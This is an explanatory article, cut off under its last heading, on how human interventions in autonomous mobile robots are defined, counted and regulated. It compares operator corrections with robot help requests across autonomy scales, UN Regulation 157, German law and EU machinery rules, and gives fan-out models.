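# Human intervention in autonomous mobile robots: correcting navigation mistakes versus acting only when the robot asks

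## What counts as an intervention and who starts it

An autonomous mobile robot chooses its own path and speed once a person has given it a task. Examples include pavement delivery robots, driverless cars, self-steering farm machines and robots that explore tunnels or disaster sites. People still have to help these robots. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among researchers and practitioners that current automation cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can. Engineers and companies therefore often describe a robot's autonomy by how rarely a person has to step in.

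A robot's intervention count depends on who can start an intervention. For example, two identical delivery robots might run the same software on the same route under different supervision. An operator watches one robot's camera feed the whole way and steers it back whenever it turns into a wrong street. The other robot drives unwatched and calls a person only when its own software registers an emergency. If the operator steps in several times and the unwatched robot never calls, the unwatched robot has the better record, even though it probably made much the same mistakes, which nobody corrected or recorded.

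An intervention, defined broadly enough to cover both robots, is any human action that changes what a robot is doing after someone has assigned its task. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a US government vocabulary for unmanned machines, defines it more narrowly as an "unanticipated action or input by a human required to complete a task". The narrower definition is hard to apply in practice because usually no one can tell afterwards whether an action was required. The broad definition counts the action of an operator who steers the robot back, whether she saved the delivery or acted a second before the robot would have found its own way.

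### Frequency, duration, trigger and control

Interventions differ in how often they happen, how long they last, who starts them and how much control the person takes. Frequency is usually expressed as an intervention rate, which is the number of interventions per kilometre, hour or task. The inverse of the rate per kilometre is the mean distance between interventions. Neither figure means much without a rule for which events count as interventions.

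An intervention rate also ignores duration. One tap on a "proceed" button and twenty minutes of joystick steering each count as one intervention. An intervention also needs a defined end, which the person need not decide. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), which deals with machines that learn from human corrections, has the machine stop requesting help once its proposed action *a_r* is close enough to the human's action *a_h*, meaning ‖*a_r* − *a_h*‖² ≤ ε for some threshold ε.

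An operator starts a correction after judging that the robot is making a mistake, while the robot itself starts a help request. Robot-learning researchers call these "human-gated" and "robot-gated" interventions. Shi and colleagues call help "reactive" when the vehicle requested it and "proactive" when an operator saw the need while monitoring. Both pairs of terms distinguish interventions by whether a person or software has to detect the problem.

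Bystanders also start interventions, and neither pair of terms covers them. In April 2026, passers-by in Turku, Finland, helped two delivery robots up a kerb they had been trying to climb for several minutes, according to Blu Radio's *Robots de entrega de comida luchan por subir una acera*. Bystanders cannot tell by looking at a robot whether it has already called its control room.

The lightest form of control is a stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a car that is parking itself: the driver sees a group of preschoolers coming, halts the manoeuvre and lets it resume when they have passed. (The EU's new Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor who can stop and restart autonomous mobile machinery, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*.)

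In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a path and the robot keeps control of its motion, whereas in remote driving the person steers the robot and sets its speed. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, found companies using names such as Fleet Response, Teleassist and TeleGuidance for much the same kind of assistance. Some designs combine assistance with remote driving. At the car developer Voyage, an operator could send a simple command or draw a path for the car to follow, and took direct control only if that wasn't enough.

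AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case of remote assistance. Construction equipment blocks a car's lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The car sends its camera and sensor data to a remote assistant, who confirms that it may follow the lines. The car then does all the driving itself.

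Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle's software uses the human input. They divide the automation into sensing, planning and acting. Input used only in sensing or planning is remote assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. An operator can therefore turn a steering wheel and still only be assisting. For example, if the vehicle cannot tell whether a dark patch ahead is an obstacle or a shadow, the software may use her steering only as evidence that she would drive straight over it, and the vehicle then continues by itself.

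Remote assistance has no real-time requirement, as Bogdoll and colleagues note, so the vehicle can wait for an answer. A remote driver must act in real time and has the authority to overrule the automation, according to FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated-driving terms. An assistant's advice, by contrast, still passes through the vehicle's own checks. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving more broadly to include any monitoring "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", so an operator who only watches, ready to brake, counts as driving.

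Advice can still be dangerous. If an assistant marks an area as drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had detected there, so its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues therefore require the assistant to monitor the vehicle whenever advice takes it outside its operational design domain (the conditions its automation was designed for), but not when it stays inside.

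Some problems require a person on site. Serve Robotics operates 2,000 delivery robots in 20 cities and sends field staff to robots that have got stuck or toppled, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026). Lifting a robot out of a pothole is neither advice nor remote driving, so a log of remote sessions would not include it.

None of these degrees of control depends on who starts the intervention. A vehicle can request remote driving, and an operator can offer advice unprompted. The frequency of interventions does not depend on it either. A robot that starts its own interventions may call for help at every kerb, while a closely watched robot may run for a week without a correction.

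### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

Under continuous monitoring, a person watches the robot and may step in at any time, while under request-only supervision people act only after a help request. Many arrangements fall in between, such as an operator who occasionally checks a row of screens and otherwise waits for calls. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a workplace close to the request-only end, where the assistant's main task is to process requests from a highly automated vehicle and the assistant is not the fallback if the automation fails.

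Request-only supervision frees people from having to watch a robot, so they can do other work or look after more robots. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives relief from continuous monitoring as the aim of its design. However, operators can then respond only after the software recognises trouble.

That software can be very simple. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based alert for a robot that explores unknown ground. The alert reports the robot as stuck when its displacement stays below 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, and as inefficient when the area it has explored does not grow over 10 seconds. On a delivery robot, rules like these would catch a machine wedged against a kerb but miss one rolling at normal speed down the wrong street, because it keeps moving and covering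 new ground. If the operator in the opening example was watching, she would see that mistake at once.

Tighter thresholds would produce more calls, many of them needless. Jiang and colleagues warn that excessive or badly timed requests frustrate operators and can lead to alert fatigue, while too few can leave them unaware of what the robot is doing. So a designer cannot make the robot call at the slightest doubt, at least not if one person is to look after many robots.

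### The safe stop

Request-only supervision is possible because of the safe stop, a state that the robot can reach by itself to limit danger. Road-vehicle standards call this state a minimal risk condition, and SAE International, the engineering standards body, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" (quoted by Bogdoll and colleagues). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says in its best practice on remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) that designers build the automation to reach this state when circumstances exceed its capabilities, and that such circumstances also serve as "triggers" for a request to a remote person. Ideally, the robot detects a problem, stops, calls and waits, so it matters little whether the answer takes five seconds or two minutes.

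The sequence can fail at the start if the robot doesn't detect the problem and so never stops. It can also fail at the end, because a stopped vehicle may itself be a hazard or an obstruction. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with automated vehicles in which first responders had to step in, either to get remote assistance for the vehicle or to disable its self-driving functions by hand. A delivery robot needs help more urgently if it stops halfway across a road than if it stops on a wide pavement, where it is at worst in the way.

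### What silence means

The harder problem is a mistake that the robot does not recognise and so does not report. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a failure "signaled" if the system detects it and warns the user, and "unsignaled" if it does not. The detection mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no warning of a real failure.

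A control room that waits for calls therefore cannot tell from silence whether the robot is working well or has made a mistake it has not detected. A dead radio link also produces silence, but the robot can send regular status messages so that a missing message triggers an alarm. Status messages do not help when the robot takes the wrong street without detecting the mistake, because it will keep reporting that all is well.

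Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, concluded from this, in comments to AutoVision News, that frequent calls for remote assistance might be a concern for economies of scale but not for safety. The safety problem, he said, arises when a vehicle should have called and instead "is driving confused without realizing it". His argument assumes that the vehicle keeps itself safe while it waits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) disputes that assumption, because a situation the automation cannot manage could already carry unreasonable risk. A call is therefore not always harmless, but Koopman's point about missed calls still holds, since a vehicle in such a situation is even worse off if it does not call.

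A drop in help requests is weak evidence that a robot has improved, because its detector may simply have become less sensitive. Raising the threshold for declaring a robot stuck from 12 seconds to two minutes, for example, would reduce requests without making the robot drive any better.

The same doubt applies to an operator who monitors the robot continuously. If she has not touched the controls for an hour, either the robot made no mistakes or she missed them.

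### Counting one trip in three ways

The number of interventions depends on the counting rule. Suppose a delivery robot covers 40 km, during which the operator corrects it four times and answers its one help request, and a passer-by frees it once from a gap in the pavement.

| What goes into the count | Interventions | Mean distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Help requests only | 1 | 40 km |
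| Operator actions (four corrections and one answered request) | 5 | 8 km |
| Everything, including the passer-by's rescue | 6 | 6.7 km |

Each of these figures is correct under its own rule, and the largest is six times the smallest. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 40 km. Even the lowest figure depends on someone recording each rescue, and passers-by have little reason to report one. Records from real vehicles follow other rules. For example, a disengagement report lists each time automated driving ended during a road test, whether the vehicle or its test driver ended it. Outside such tests there may be no figure at all. In 2026, seven operators of automated vehicles refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

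Suppose the same robot repeats the trip with nobody watching, so no operator makes the four corrections. If the help request and the rescue happen as before, the total number of interventions falls from six to two and the mean distance between interventions rises from 6.7 km to 20 km, even though the robot has not changed.

The four mistakes still happen, however. The robot might notice its error and find its own way back. It might reach a safe stop and send a request, which would raise the count again. Or it might carry on down the wrong street, in which case no count of interventions would include the mistake. To tell which of these happened, someone would need a separate record of where the robot went, such as video that a person checks after the trip.

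## How autonomy scales, standards and laws classify interventions

Most buyers and regulators see a robot's autonomy level, such as "Level 4" or "fully autonomous", but never its intervention log. The level depends on someone's rule for grading observations of people and robots. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, a commentary on military robots, observes that published levels of autonomy rarely agree.

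A robot's autonomy grade can depend on the rule for classifying interventions. Suppose a robot takes eight hours to complete a 40 km delivery run. An operator watches throughout, makes four 30-second corrections and spends two minutes answering the robot's one request for help. If the robot repeats the run with nobody watching, the only intervention is the two-minute answer to its request. Any difference between the grades for the two runs comes from the supervision.

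### The three axes of ALFUS

ALFUS grew out of a working group that NIST convened in July 2003, with members from military laboratories, other government bodies and their contractors. The group's early work served the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which planned to use a large family of robots. After 17 workshops, the group had produced two volumes, one of definitions and one of measures.

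In the volume of measures, NIST defines autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in order to reach the goals assigned to it. The framework grades a machine on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers matters such as the number of subtasks, the coordination with other machines and the amount of planning the robot does as it goes.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, traffic and radio interference, among other things.
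- Human independence covers how little people have to do during the mission.

NIST calls the combination of the three axes "contextual autonomous capability", but "autonomy level" refers to only one of them. In its volume of definitions, NIST equates the autonomy level with human independence. The working group originally named this axis "human-robot interaction" and renamed it so that a higher score would mean more autonomy, as on the other two axes. So although NIST defines autonomy as an ability, the level mostly measures how little people are involved.

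NIST distinguishes five roles a person can have towards a robot: supervisor, teammate, operator, mechanic and bystander. Only the first three affect the robot's level of autonomy. The passers-by in Turku who helped two robots up a kerb would not change the robots' level, and neither, it seems, would a technician who comes out to repair one.

NIST's definition of intervention covers only *unanticipated* human input. If a robot is designed to ask permission at every road crossing, its requests are planned, so on a strict reading answering them is not intervention, even if operators answer fifty a day. The time they spend answering would still count as interaction time, which is one reason to look at the separate measures as well as the definition.

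### How ALFUS scores human independence

| Measure | How NIST scores it | What counts as most independent |
|---|---|---|
| Robot initiation | Seven ranks | The robot finds the right people and negotiates with them |
| Human intervention time | Percentage of mission time | Close to 0% |
| Human planning | Percentage of the plan that people made beforehand | A low percentage |
| Level of interaction | Seven ranks, from assigning a mission down to controlling individual motors | People only assign the mission |
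| Operator workload | Low, medium or high, with no agreed thresholds | Low |

The framework's editor, Huang, gives a slightly different list in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*: intervention frequency and duration, the percentage of interactions that the robot starts, operator workload, operator skill and the ratio of operators to robots. Huang also gives a sample customer specification, with an intervention frequency of 20%, "mid pressure" workload, six months of training and one operator per robot. The 20% is hard to interpret, because a frequency should be given per unit, such as per hour or per kilometre, and a percentage looks more like a share of time.

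Some of these measures were unfinished. For workload, NIST asks whether evaluators should count the screens an operator handles, the mouse clicks a task takes, or the share of time the operator can look away. The last would clearly separate continuous monitoring from request-only supervision, because an operator who waits for calls can look away nearly all the time. The ratio of operators to robots matters for a related reason, since it limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after.

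#### Does asking for help raise the score?

The ranked measure does, in a sense, treat a robot that can start communication with people as more autonomous, because NIST associates a higher rank with a higher level of autonomy. The lowest rank goes to a robot that relies on people to decide what it should communicate. Higher ranks go, in ascending order, to a robot that asks the operator to approve an action, one that starts appropriate communication with the operator, one that contacts the correct individual, and one that negotiates. But the rank describes the robot's ability to communicate and does not depend on how many of the interventions the robot started.

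Huang's list does include the percentage of interactions that the robot starts, but it doesn't indicate whether a higher percentage is better. A higher percentage isn't necessarily better, because it can rise without any change in the robot. On the watched delivery run, the robot started one of five interactions, or 20%. On the unwatched run, the same robot started the only interaction, or 100%, because there were no corrections.

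The percentage can also rise because the robot asks for help more often, even if it needs just as many corrections. If it made 16 requests and still needed four corrections, the percentage would be 80%, but the operator would be busier than before. If the robot never asked and nobody was watching to correct it, the percentage would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Requests also affect the other measures, because answering them takes human time and more intervention time lowers the level. A robot is therefore rated higher for being able to ask for help but lower for the time people spend answering. These criteria can be compatible, since a good human colleague also knows whom to call and seldom needs to. However, a developer can improve the overall grade by making the robot ask for help less readily.

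#### Whether watching counts

NIST roughly classifies levels of autonomy by the percentage of time a human interacts with the robot. Human interaction approaches zero at the highest level of autonomy. The bands below it are 6 to 35%, 36 to 65% and 66 to 95%, and remote control is at the bottom.

On the watched delivery run, the operator acted for four of the 480 minutes, or 0.8% of the time, which puts the robot near the top of the autonomy scale. But she watched for all eight hours. NIST suggests that evaluators might divide interaction time into actuation time, monitoring time and other parts, but leaves the details for later work. If monitoring time counts in full, human interaction on the same run is 100% and the robot is at the remote-control end of the scale.

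A guideline elsewhere in the volume favours leaving out the time people spend taking part in an operation. NIST notes that people could take part all the time without doing the robot's sensing, planning or acting for it, so the autonomy level should depend on how much of that work the robot does. This seems reasonable for judging the software. It is less helpful for working out how many staff a fleet needs, because a person who watches full-time but never acts has no effect on the level.

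#### Averages and weak points

The framework combines the scores for an axis as a weighted average. NIST had no settled guidance on weights, so it provisionally allowed only zero (irrelevant) and one (relevant). The framework also scores each subtask separately, then averages those scores level by level to get a score for the whole mission.

An average can hide a serious weakness. A robot that cannot call anyone might score 0 for initiation but 10 each for intervention time, planning and level of interaction, giving it an average of 7.5 out of 10. Huang discusses the same problem for mission complexity, where a level 7 could conceal very poor latency. Huang lists the alternative of taking the lowest score, which would give this robot a 0, but objects that this method over-constrains designers and makes robots expensive. NIST also says that a weighted minimum may suit some cases better than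 an average.

For request-only supervision, the minimum looks like the better rule, because supervision fails if the robot cannot call for help. But it would catch only a robot that has no means to ask. A robot with an excellent calling system and a poor detector would keep its high rank, because an evaluator can see the calling system in the design but not the mistakes the detector will miss.

The resulting number does not transfer well between programmes, because NIST lets each one define its own levels from the reference bands. The Army programme's lead contractor, for example, chose five: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. A robot's level may also change during a mission, and NIST left open how to relate the level at a given moment to the nominal one.

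### Scales with other criteria

#### Who decides and who finds out

Many later writers have borrowed a scale named after Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied human control of automated machines. The scale describes the computer's role in a single decision. In the version that Huang reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1 and a complete set of options at level 2. It narrows the options at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts by itself, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards. The computer must inform the person at level 7, but at level 8 it does so only if asked. At level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

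A robot whose operator watches a live camera feed fits best at level 7, because the operator can see what it has done even if it reports nothing. If the robot displays each turn in advance and gives the operator time to object, it is at level 6. An unwatched robot is at level 9 while it drives, because its software determines whether it reports anything to a person. It drops to level 5 or below when it stops to ask about a blocked path, then returns to level 9 when it resumes driving.

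Sheridan's scale is unusual in grading what the person finds out. The level at which the computer controls all the information the person receives is just one below the level at which it ignores people. This placement fairly reflects the danger of undetected failures, but a higher number on the scale means more automation, and a reader who takes it to mean a better robot would draw the wrong conclusion.

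#### Share of time under human control

Holly Yanco and Jill Drury's *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction* (2004) uses a simpler measure. Autonomy is the percentage of time the robot carries out its task on its own, and intervention is the percentage of time a person must control it. The two add up to 100%.

The watched robot scores 99.2% autonomy and the unwatched robot 99.6%. If answering the request involved only remote assistance, with the robot controlling its own motion, the unwatched robot arguably scores 100%. Neither monitoring nor who started the intervention affects the score. Unlike an intervention rate, though, the score accounts for how long interventions last.

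#### Who takes the initiative

*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014), sorts robot autonomy into ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy, by who does the sensing, planning and acting. Two neighbouring levels match the two arrangements almost exactly. In both, the robot does the task. In "shared control with human initiative", a person monitors the robot's progress and may step in if it has difficulty. In "shared control with robot initiative", which ranks higher, the robot can prompt a person for help when it has difficulty.

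But continuous monitoring also appears higher on the scale, in "supervisory control", just below full autonomy, where the robot performs every part of the task while a person monitors it and can override it. So a continuously monitored robot could rank either below or above one that asks for help. The difference seems to be whether the robot is likely to need the person, which an evaluator can't tell from the arrangement alone. The evaluator would also have to know how often the operator intervenes and whether each intervention was justified.

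#### Who is the fallback

SAE J3016, the standard behind most references to "Level 4" cars, classifies automated driving features by how they divide the work between the human and the system. At Level 2, the driver supervises and corrects the car as needed. At Level 3, the system drives, and a person must be ready to take over on request. According to *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching resource from roboticlab.eu, a Level 3 driver may use a phone or watch a film but must still intervene when the car notifies them. At Level 4, the system provides the fallback within the conditions it was built for, so the driver may sleep.

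J3016 applies to road vehicles, so the delivery robot fits only by analogy. A robot designed to rely on corrections from an operator who watches it resembles Level 2. An unwatched robot that needs a human to answer its requests quickly resembles Level 3, and one that can reach a safe stop by itself resembles Level 4. The number of requests doesn't affect the level, so a Level 4 vehicle may stop and call for help ten times a day.

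A vehicle's J3016 level also depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A prototype intended for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and corrects it. The levels are therefore useful for assigning responsibilities but rather poor evidence of performance, since a company can truthfully describe its vehicle as Level 4 before anyone has established how well it drives.

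#### Time between interventions

A scale for field robots comes closest to the everyday idea that a robot is autonomous if it rarely needs people. Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman, who founded the farm-robot company EarthSense, developed it with Katherine Driggs-Campbell of the University of Illinois, according to No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy*. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, sets out the scale as follows.

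| Level | Time between interventions | Nickname | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | None | Steers the robot remotely throughout |
| 1 | 5 minutes | "Hands off" | Keeps the robot in view |
| 2 | 1 hour | "Eyes off" | Stays in or near the field |
| 3 | 8 hours | "Mind off" | Looks after a whole group of robots |
| 4 | 3 days | "Monitoring off" | Supervises from elsewhere |
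| 5 | Not applicable | "Development off" | Leaves further improvement to the robots |

The scale appeals to farmers because its times correspond to working arrangements. If a robot needs help every five minutes, someone has to follow it along the rows. If it needs help every hour, that person can do other jobs nearby, and at eight hours one person can look after a group of robots. No-Till Farmer reports that Level 4 also requires equipment in the field, including base stations where robots get fresh batteries and minor repairs. A robot's level may therefore depend partly on its base station.

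The nicknames are easy to confuse with those used for J3016. "Eyes off" is Level 2 here but Level 3 for cars, and "mind off" is Level 3 here but Level 4 for cars. The nicknames also fit this scale's own levels loosely. A Level 2 robot is "eyes off", yet a person must keep monitoring it in case it needs rescuing. Level 3 robots can supposedly handle unusual situations for several days, but the stated time between interventions is up to eight hours.

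The greater difficulty is that the scale ties the time between interventions to the supervision arrangement, although the two can vary independently. On the watched delivery run, the operator acted five times in eight hours, or once every 96 minutes on average, which is roughly Level 2. The unwatched robot had one intervention in eight hours, and it qualifies for Level 3 because the operator stopped watching.

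#### The two runs compared

| Scale | Watched run | Unwatched run |
|---|---|---|
| ALFUS, intervention time only | 0.8%, or 100% if watching counts | 0.4% |
| Sheridan | Level 7, or 6 with time for a veto | Level 9, dropping to 5 or below during a request |
| Yanco and Drury | 99.2% autonomous | 99.6% autonomous, or 100% |
| Beer and colleagues | Shared control with human initiative, or supervisory control | Shared control with robot initiative |
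| SAE J3016, by analogy | Level 2, or Level 4 under test | Level 3 or 4 |
| Time between interventions | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Yanco and Drury's measure barely distinguishes the runs. The unwatched robot does clearly better on time between interventions, and the runs' ranking on Beer and colleagues' taxonomy depends on which kind of monitoring the evaluator considers. None of the grades reflects the four wrong turns on the second run.

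### Washing machines, ants and silent robots

A scale that measures only human independence would rank a washing machine, which needs no human help during its cycle, above a robot that crosses a city and calls for advice once. NIST uses this example to explain why it measures autonomy on three axes. The machine may score very high for independence, but its mission and environment are simple.

The working group also kept returning to the question of whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy if both are fully autonomous. NIST concedes that the two might have the same number but says their contexts are totally different. It advises a programme to set its required level of autonomy once it understands the mission and the environment. On this view, "human independence 8" means little unless the rating specifies both, as in "8 for parcel delivery on these pavements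 in daylight", which someone can test.

Comparing levels only within a context deals with the washing machine example. But it also means a buyer can't use them to judge whether a farm robot is more autonomous than a delivery robot, although people often use them this way. NIST says comparisons between programmes might or might not be feasible, and it regards a single overall index as an oversimplification. In its example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and human independence add up to 15, but so do 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6. A machine that does an easy job alone could therefore get the same total as one that does a hard job with some help.

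Holding the environment constant is also difficult. NIST proposes to measure environmental complexity as the ratio of all the moves a robot could make to the correct ones. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is correct and the complexity is 1. At a junction with four streets, only one of which leads to the customer, it would be 4. If no correct move exists, the complexity is infinite. But the correct moves depend partly on the robot. NIST points out that a large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, while the small one can use a narrow bridge. Two robots on the same pavement may therefore face environments of different complexity.

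These complications don't apply to the two delivery runs, since the robot, mission and route are identical. Context therefore can't explain the difference in their grades. The remaining objection is that a robot that never asks for help looks independent. The initiation ranks partly address this by giving the lowest rank to a robot that has no way of asking. They don't account for a robot that could ask but hasn't detected that it is lost.

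NIST could also reply that it assumes the mission goals contain the performance requirements, such as tolerances and safety margins. Huang's sample specification includes a 90% success rate. A robot that delivers to the wrong address has then failed the mission, however independent it was. This works only if someone checks the result. A customer's complaint would quickly reveal a wrong address, but a check of the result would probably not reveal that a robot had strayed into a cycle lane for a kilometre and then arrived on time.

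Other frameworks deliberately separate success from autonomy. Under NCAP (Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential), a later method for grading unmanned systems, a machine that operates autonomously but fails completely at its mission has the same level as one that succeeds, according to roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*. Stating the separation this plainly helps keep readers from taking a high level as a sign of competence, but problems arise when a company or a journalist uses the level as a safety claim.

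NIST postulates, but doesn't test, that a mission's risk grows with the gap between the capability it requires and what the machine has. A robot with modest autonomy on an easy route could therefore be safer than a highly autonomous one on a route beyond its abilities. NIST also warns that the operator must be able to understand what the machine is doing even during fully autonomous operation, because otherwise an intervention might go wrong. An operator who has been waiting for the robot to ask for help is likely to understand less of the situation than one who has been watching.

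### How laws assign the trigger

A law has to specify who must act and when, which an autonomy scale can leave vague. Three sets of European and international rules rely largely on the machine to raise the alarm, but they differ in what happens after that.

#### UN Regulation 157: the car asks, then stops

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while a driver remains in the seat. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

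The regulation's central mechanism is the transition demand, a request from the system that the driver take over. If the reason is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond. If something unexpected prevents the system from continuing, it must issue the demand once it detects the problem. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a stop. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started, unless a severe failure justifies an earlier start.

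The driver can still correct the car by taking over unprompted at any time, but the system's safety doesn't depend on this. The car has to monitor the driver, checking that they are in the seat with the belt fastened and looking for signs that they are available, such as eye movements or use of the controls. If those signs are missing, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand. Experiments on takeover times can test whether ten seconds is enough for someone who has been reading.

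Industrial plants provide a precedent for turning to the human first and stopping automatically second. NIST describes a safety model for process plants with eight layers, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. Alarms and operator intervention form the third layer, and automatic shutdown forms the fourth. In a plant, the process may continue while the operator considers the alarm. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the automation has to keep driving safely while it waits for the help it has requested.

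Regulation 157 also requires a data recorder that stores transition demands, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres and minimum risk manoeuvres. This data can be used to distinguish help requests from corrections afterwards, which many fleet records don't allow. But if the system never detects a problem, no transition demand is recorded, and the first entry is whatever happened next, perhaps an override or a collision.

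#### German law: the vehicle stops, then asks

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since July 2021 (sections 1d to 1l), and a 2022 ordinance adds the technical and operational details. The Act requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres. It also makes request-only supervision a condition, since the vehicle must be able to handle the driving task within its area without this person permanently monitoring it.

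Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could get past only by crossing a solid line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the vehicle must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor decides whether to approve one. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

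This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, except that here the computer can also reject the person's choice. It is remote assistance, since the supervisor never steers. Because the vehicle stops before it asks, a two-minute delay in answering is safer than it would be under Regulation 157, provided the vehicle has stopped somewhere harmless.

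The supervisor's main duties also begin with signals from the vehicle. The supervisor must assess a manoeuvre when the vehicle indicates that it needs a decision, and must deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. The supervisor can deactivate the function at any time, and so could act on a mistake they happened to notice, but they have no general duty to watch for mistakes.

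All this depends on another requirement in the same list, that the vehicle recognise when it reaches the limits of its system and then put itself into a minimal risk condition. The law thus prohibits undetected failures in advance. The approval authority can demand this of the manufacturer, but the rule can't guarantee that a given vehicle will recognise a situation its designers didn't foresee.

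#### EU machinery rules: a supervisor with few powers

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery introduces rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as self-driving farm machines, whose safety functions work in its operating area without constant interaction by an operator. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force.

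Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as remote and *non-permanent* surveillance. The supervisor may use it only to stop and start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and into a safe state. She may do so only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while its protective devices are working. She can't use the function to correct a slightly wrong path and let the machine carry on, as the operator of the watched delivery robot did.

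A plausible reason for the narrow powers is that a person who looks in occasionally knows less about the situation than one who has been watching, so the orders she can give should be hard to get wrong. Restarting is the riskiest of these orders, which may be why the regulation requires that she can see the area first.

The information requirements are much broader. When the supervisory function is active, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe position, and it must alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her intervention. If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. This rule prevents a machine from continuing to work without sending alerts because its supervisory function isn't working. Alerting the supervisor to unforeseen situations is more demanding, because the machine's sensors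 and software still have to detect that something is wrong. If they fail to, a supervisor who checks only occasionally may also miss the problem.

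## Models of how often a robot needs help and when it should ask

A supervisor who checks on a robot only occasionally needs to know how long she can leave it alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this period the robot's neglect time. In their model, the robot's performance falls the longer it goes without attention, and neglect time ends when performance drops below the lowest level the user will accept. A remotely steered robot has almost no neglect time, because its performance collapses as soon as the operator looks away.

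Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, compare neglecting a robot to controlling it over a slow radio link. They put the round-trip delay at about 5 seconds for the moon and 45 minutes for Mars. An operator who turns to another robot for five minutes in effect adds a five-minute delay to her link with the first. Engineers can therefore use methods for operating robots over slow links, such as sending a robot waypoints instead of steering it.

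### How many robots one person can serve

Interaction time is how long a person spends on a robot each time it needs her, including the time she spends working out what is going on. Together with neglect time it gives the fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 of every 32 minutes of the operator's time, so she can serve at most 32/2 = 16 robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time. This also gives 16 if the robot keeps moving while the operator helps it, but 15 if it stands still, because one of the 16 is then always stopped while she helps it.

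Halving the help time to one minute raises the maximum to 31 robots, and so does doubling the neglect time to an hour. But neglect time alone is a poor target. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase it just by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots that were heading for dead ends before they got stuck, and gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

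Under request-only supervision nobody is watching for mistakes, so a robot may call for help long after it goes wrong. Suppose the delivery robot turns into a wrong street at 10 minutes but doesn't call until minute 30. A company that measures neglect time by calls will calculate a fan-out of (30 + 2)/2 = 16. Measuring it by acceptable performance would give (10 + 2)/2 = 6.

### Crandall's experiment

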